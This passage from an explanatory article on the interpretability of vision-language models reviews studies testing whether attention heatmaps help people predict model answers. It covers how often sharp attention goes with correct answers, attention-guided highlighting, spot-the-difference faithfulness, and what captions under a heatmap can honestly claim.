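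Jaunet and colleagues directly tested one of the experts' inferences. For the question "Is the person wearing shorts?", all six experts concluded from the first layer connecting words and objects that the model had found the right objects. One added that without a good match there, the model might fall back on dataset biases. When Jaunet and colleagues pruned the four heads in that layer, the answer changed from "yes", which was correct but rare, to "no", the most common answer. For this photo, the result supported the hypothesis the expert had drawn from the attention map.

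### Feedback helped people more than attention maps

Jaunet and colleagues note that an earlier experiment with attention maps reached a similar score of about 75%. That experiment, reported in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018), did have control groups. The researchers recruited 280 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and collected 28,000 predictions about a 2016 model with attention over both the photo and the question. Each worker saw one question, such as "What color is the umbrella?", with 100 photos, the first 50 for training and the rest for testing. Some workers predicted whether the model would be right, while others predicted its exact answer by choosing from a list.

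During training, some groups learned after each prediction what the model had done. This feedback was enough to reach the 75%:

| | Will the model be right? | What will it answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed guess | 58.3% (always "right") | 31.4% (most common answer to that question) |
| People without feedback | 62.7% | 21.3% |
| People with feedback on 50 photos | 75.8% | 51.1% |
| VisQA's experts, on another model and other questions | about 75% | 61% |

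Other groups also saw an explanation, either the model's attention over the photo and the question, a gradient-based heatmap called Grad-CAM, or a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers. None made a statistically significant difference, whether people saw the explanations throughout, only during training, or only during the test and without feedback.

The experiment spread its 280 workers over two tasks and several conditions, so it could have missed a gain of a few points. It also used a model that is now ten years old. Still, it is the better guide to VisQA's result because it shows that people can reach 75% without an attention map.

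The maps did contain some information about when the model would fail. A small network given the question and the Grad-CAM map predicted the model's failures with 73% accuracy, compared with 65% when given the question and ordinary image features. The network had far more training examples than the workers did. Chandrasekaran and colleagues mention that when they tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that were not there.

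### Newer studies with people

Three recent studies of newer systems used human participants, but none tested whether an ordinary attention map helps people predict an answer.

*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) tests the first inference, where the model looked. The study recruited 200 people and showed them heatmaps for photos with at least two kinds of object, without the text prompt behind each map. It asked them to name the object that the model was focusing on and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Hiding the prompt was sensible, because people who know that a map is for "dog" will tend to find the dog in it. However, the study excluded anyone who misread one particularly clear heatmap, which removes careless answers but also some people who have real difficulty reading heatmaps.

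*Believing without Seeing* (2025) measures whether people accept wrong answers, which matters more to users than whether they like an explanation. Participants judged a model's answers from written context without seeing the photo. Each condition had a separate group of 30 participants and 300 judgements per dataset. The study counts over-reliance (believing a wrong answer) separately from under-reliance. The same design would suit heatmaps, with one group seeing the photo and answer and another also seeing the map. If the map makes people accept more right answers and more wrong ones, it has raised their trust without improving their judgement.

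*Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (Indrehus, Duric and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging result, using a model with a different design. To answer a question about a scanned document, the model draws a heatmap of relevant areas, then a box around the answer, and finally reads the answer from that box alone. In a study, 17 participants reliably told right answers from wrong ones and could work out the correct answer from the explanation.

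In this system, the box's location indicates whether the answer is correct. The box covered 70% of the true answer region on average when the answer was right, and 13% when it was wrong. A reader can also check the answer by reading the text in the box. Neither advantage applies to a heatmap from an ordinary vision-language model, because that model can also use the rest of the photo. The restriction also reduces accuracy. On the larger of two document datasets, the system answered 61% of questions correctly, compared with 80% for an unrestricted model, although that model also worked with eight times as many patches.

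### Sharp attention and correct answers

A model looks more confident when its heatmap has one compact bright spot than when it has scattered spots. Mann and colleagues used their VLM Reliability Probe to test whether compact heatmaps also go with better answers. They pooled 3,090 items: 1,000 questions about whether an object is present, 2,000 on counting and spatial relations, and 90 open-ended prompts. The models were LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B.

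Each layer's attention was averaged over heads and answer tokens, and the resulting map was summarised by two numbers. The component count is one less than the number of separate bright areas left after thresholding the map. The entropy, here computed over single patches, measures how widely the attention is spread.

The correlation with correctness was 0.001 for the component count (95% interval −0.034 to 0.036) and −0.012 for the entropy (−0.047 to 0.024). Even the largest plausible correlation would be too weak to be useful for judging a single answer.

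Neither number measures where the attention falls, and VisQA's k-number doesn't either. The result is therefore good evidence that a sharp map is not a reason to trust an answer, but it doesn't show whether answers are more often right when the attention is on the right object.

Sink tokens also make attention maps harder to interpret. In one example, PaliGemma answered "no" when asked whether a dog was wearing a collar, although the dog had one. Mann and colleagues describe the model's attention as sharply focused on the dog. The entropy was 0.321, which is only possible if a single patch held at least 90% of the image attention. That patch could be a sink that happens to lie on the dog.

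The averages may also combine opposite patterns, with a sharp map being a mildly good sign for one type of question and a mildly bad one for another. In about 15% of the errors that Mann and colleagues examined in LLaVA-1.5, attention formed one compact area on the relevant object. In about 22% of correct cases, attention was scattered, mostly for questions about the whole scene, such as whether the day was rainy.

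Attention can still affect a model's answer without indicating whether that answer is correct. The masking test in the previous section suggested that a model may need to process the right part of the photo to answer, but can still get the answer wrong after doing so.

A trained classifier can extract more from the maps than a person can. Mann and colleagues gave a small network the attention maps from all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5, 18,432 numbers per question, and trained it to predict whether the answer was right. They measured its success by AUROC, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5 on questions about whether an object is present:

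| What predicts correctness | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Entropy of the attention map | 0.504 |
| Model's confidence in its answer | 0.541 |
| Linear probe on the last layer's internal vectors | 0.620 |
| Network trained on attention from all layers | 0.725 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.784 |
| Probe on the internal vectors of the best layer | 0.956 |

Correctness can be predicted much better from the internal vectors than from the attention maps, but only with the right probe and layer. The advantage is smaller for PaliGemma, where the best-layer probe scored 0.738 on the same questions. On two other datasets, PaliGemma's own confidence predicted correctness better than the probe did.

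Checking whether repeated answers agree is easier, since it needs no access to the model's internals. In one photo with three baseball players, LLaVA-1.5's attention formed three separate areas, yet the model answered "four" with a probability of 0.92. When the model answers such counting questions several times, it often switches between "three" and "four", a sign to the user that something is wrong. When all ten samples agreed, the answer was right 90.8% of the time, but sampling ten answers takes ten times the computation.

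*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same correlations from the same 3,090 items. The two papers share most of their authors, so they count as one line of evidence. After the researchers bypassed one feed-forward block in Qwen2-VL, accuracy rose from 55% to 60% in one paper and to 65% in the other, though both give the gain as 5 points. Independent researchers have not yet confirmed the near-zero correlations on larger and newer models.

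### Attending to the evidence and still answering wrongly

In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that a model can attend to the right part of an image and still answer wrongly. They used photos and documents in which people had marked the evidence for each answer, and compared attention inside and outside the marked areas. In the deeper layers, patches in the marked areas received much more attention than the others, even when the model's answer was wrong. In one example, the model attended to the right text on a product but added "nano receiver" to the brand name "logitech", presumably because the two often occur together in its training data.

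These curves average many wrong answers, so they do not show in how many of them the model attended to the evidence. Strong attention to a line of small print also does not show that the model could read it. Liu and colleagues therefore tried to make the models use the evidence.

Their method first ranks the layers by how well their attention finds marked evidence in about 100 examples, and keeps the top 10%. For a new question, it averages the maps from those layers, removes isolated bright patches and smooths the result. It then darkens the rest of the photo and asks the question again. If ẽ is the smoothed map, each pixel's brightness is multiplied by

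α + (1 − α) ẽ, with α = 0.5

so a pixel with no attention keeps half of its brightness. The method needs no training.

Highlighting the regions that received attention raised the share of answers exactly matching the reference by an average of 5.67 percentage points across eight models and four datasets that mostly involve reading text. LLaVA-NeXT-7B gained the most, at 11.1 points. However, Liu and colleagues had technical problems extracting attention from the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models, so they used Qwen2.5-VL's attention to choose the regions for these models. The 11.1-point gain therefore shows that LLaVA-NeXT-7B benefited from being shown where another model attended, not that it had found the evidence itself.

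The four models that used their own attention gained 5.5 points on average. The table also shows how well these models' maps located the evidence, again measured by AUROC.

| Model | Evidence located, all layers | Evidence located, full method | Exact answers before | Exact answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.685 | 0.852 | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.570 | 0.791 | 69.3% | 75.8% |
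| Gemma 3 4B | 0.595 | 0.800 | 56.6% | 61.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.618 | 0.812 | 69.3% | 75.3% |

The gains amount to a net 11% to 21% of each model's errors corrected. For those questions, the evidence was readable and the model's attention was on it, but the model had not used it properly. Most errors remained, and these could have come from reading, reasoning or the wording of the answer. Simply telling the models to pay attention to the visual evidence changed the scores by less than one point. A random highlight would have been a useful further control.

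The table also affects the simplest inference, which is what parts of the input the model attended to. An average over all layers of Qwen2.5-VL-32B located the evidence only slightly better than chance, while the cleaned map from the selected layers located it quite well. A poor map can therefore mean the developer averaged the wrong layers.

Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SPD-Faith Bench*, describe a similar gap in a spot-the-difference task. Their benchmark has 3,000 pairs of photos that differ in an object's colour, position or presence. In some examples, the map shows no attention at the changed spot and the model seems to guess. In others, attention falls on the right spot, but the model describes the change wrongly. Lv and colleagues illustrate both failures with maps but do not report how often each occurs, so the examples support Liu and colleagues' finding but do not measure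 it.

Lv and colleagues measured a related gap in the models' answers. GLM-4.5V detected a difference between two photos in 92.5% of cases, but scored only 58.3% on whether its written reasoning matched the actual differences. They call the second score faithfulness, though it compares the reasoning with the photos, not with what the model's output depended on.

Their benchmark also includes a check that anyone can run without access to attention. The user asks the model whether the two photos are the same and, separately, whether they are different. GPT-4o contradicted itself on 5.0% of easy pairs and 22.8% of hard ones. A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, which a heatmap cannot do. But consistent answers can both be wrong, and the contradiction rate did not rise with difficulty in every model. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it fell from 23.0% on easy pairs to 12.2% on hard ones.

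### Recognising a shortcut

A model that attends to areas outside the object in question isn't necessarily taking a shortcut. Shen gives examples in which the model answered correctly but its relevance maps highlighted the surface and lines of a sports court, while people had looked at the players. Court markings can identify a sport as well as the players can. Whether relying on them counts as a shortcut depends on the question, because they are good evidence for which sport it is but not for whether anyone is playing.

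It is harder to notice the reverse mistake, which is to rule out a shortcut because the map is centred on the banana. A shortcut is a pattern across inputs, so a single map is poor evidence of whether the model uses one. The Mechanical Turk workers learned such patterns from the model's answers. After feedback, they knew that it usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?" and that it was bad at detailed counting. A developer can find such patterns by collecting a few dozen answers to one question.

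### What to write under a heatmap

A caption should claim no more than someone has measured. For the banana, different captions need different evidence:

| Caption | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "These patches received 40% of the image attention in the heads shown." | The attention weights |
| "The model attended mainly to the banana." | The weights, plus a check for sink tokens |
| "The answer depended on the banana." | A deletion test with random masks of the same size and shape |
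| "The model read the colour from the photo." | The answer changes when someone repaints the fruit |
| "The model ignored the mug." | Hiding or changing the mug makes no difference to the output |
| "The answer is probably right." | The model's accuracy on similar questions, or a tested signal such as agreement among repeated answers |

The fifth caption may be wrong because information about the mug could have reached the answer through other tokens or through heads that the map leaves out. The mistake is easy to make because a dark area on the map looks like one the model did not use. The map does not help with the last caption unless someone has tested how well it predicts correctness for that model and type of question.

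"The model looked at the banana" is common shorthand for the second caption, but many readers will take it to mean the third or fourth. A more careful version might read: "This map shows attention from the last word of the question, averaged over three heads selected on other photos. The image received 12% of all attention, and the outlined patches received half of that. Covering them changed the answer, while covering 19 random areas of the same shape did not."
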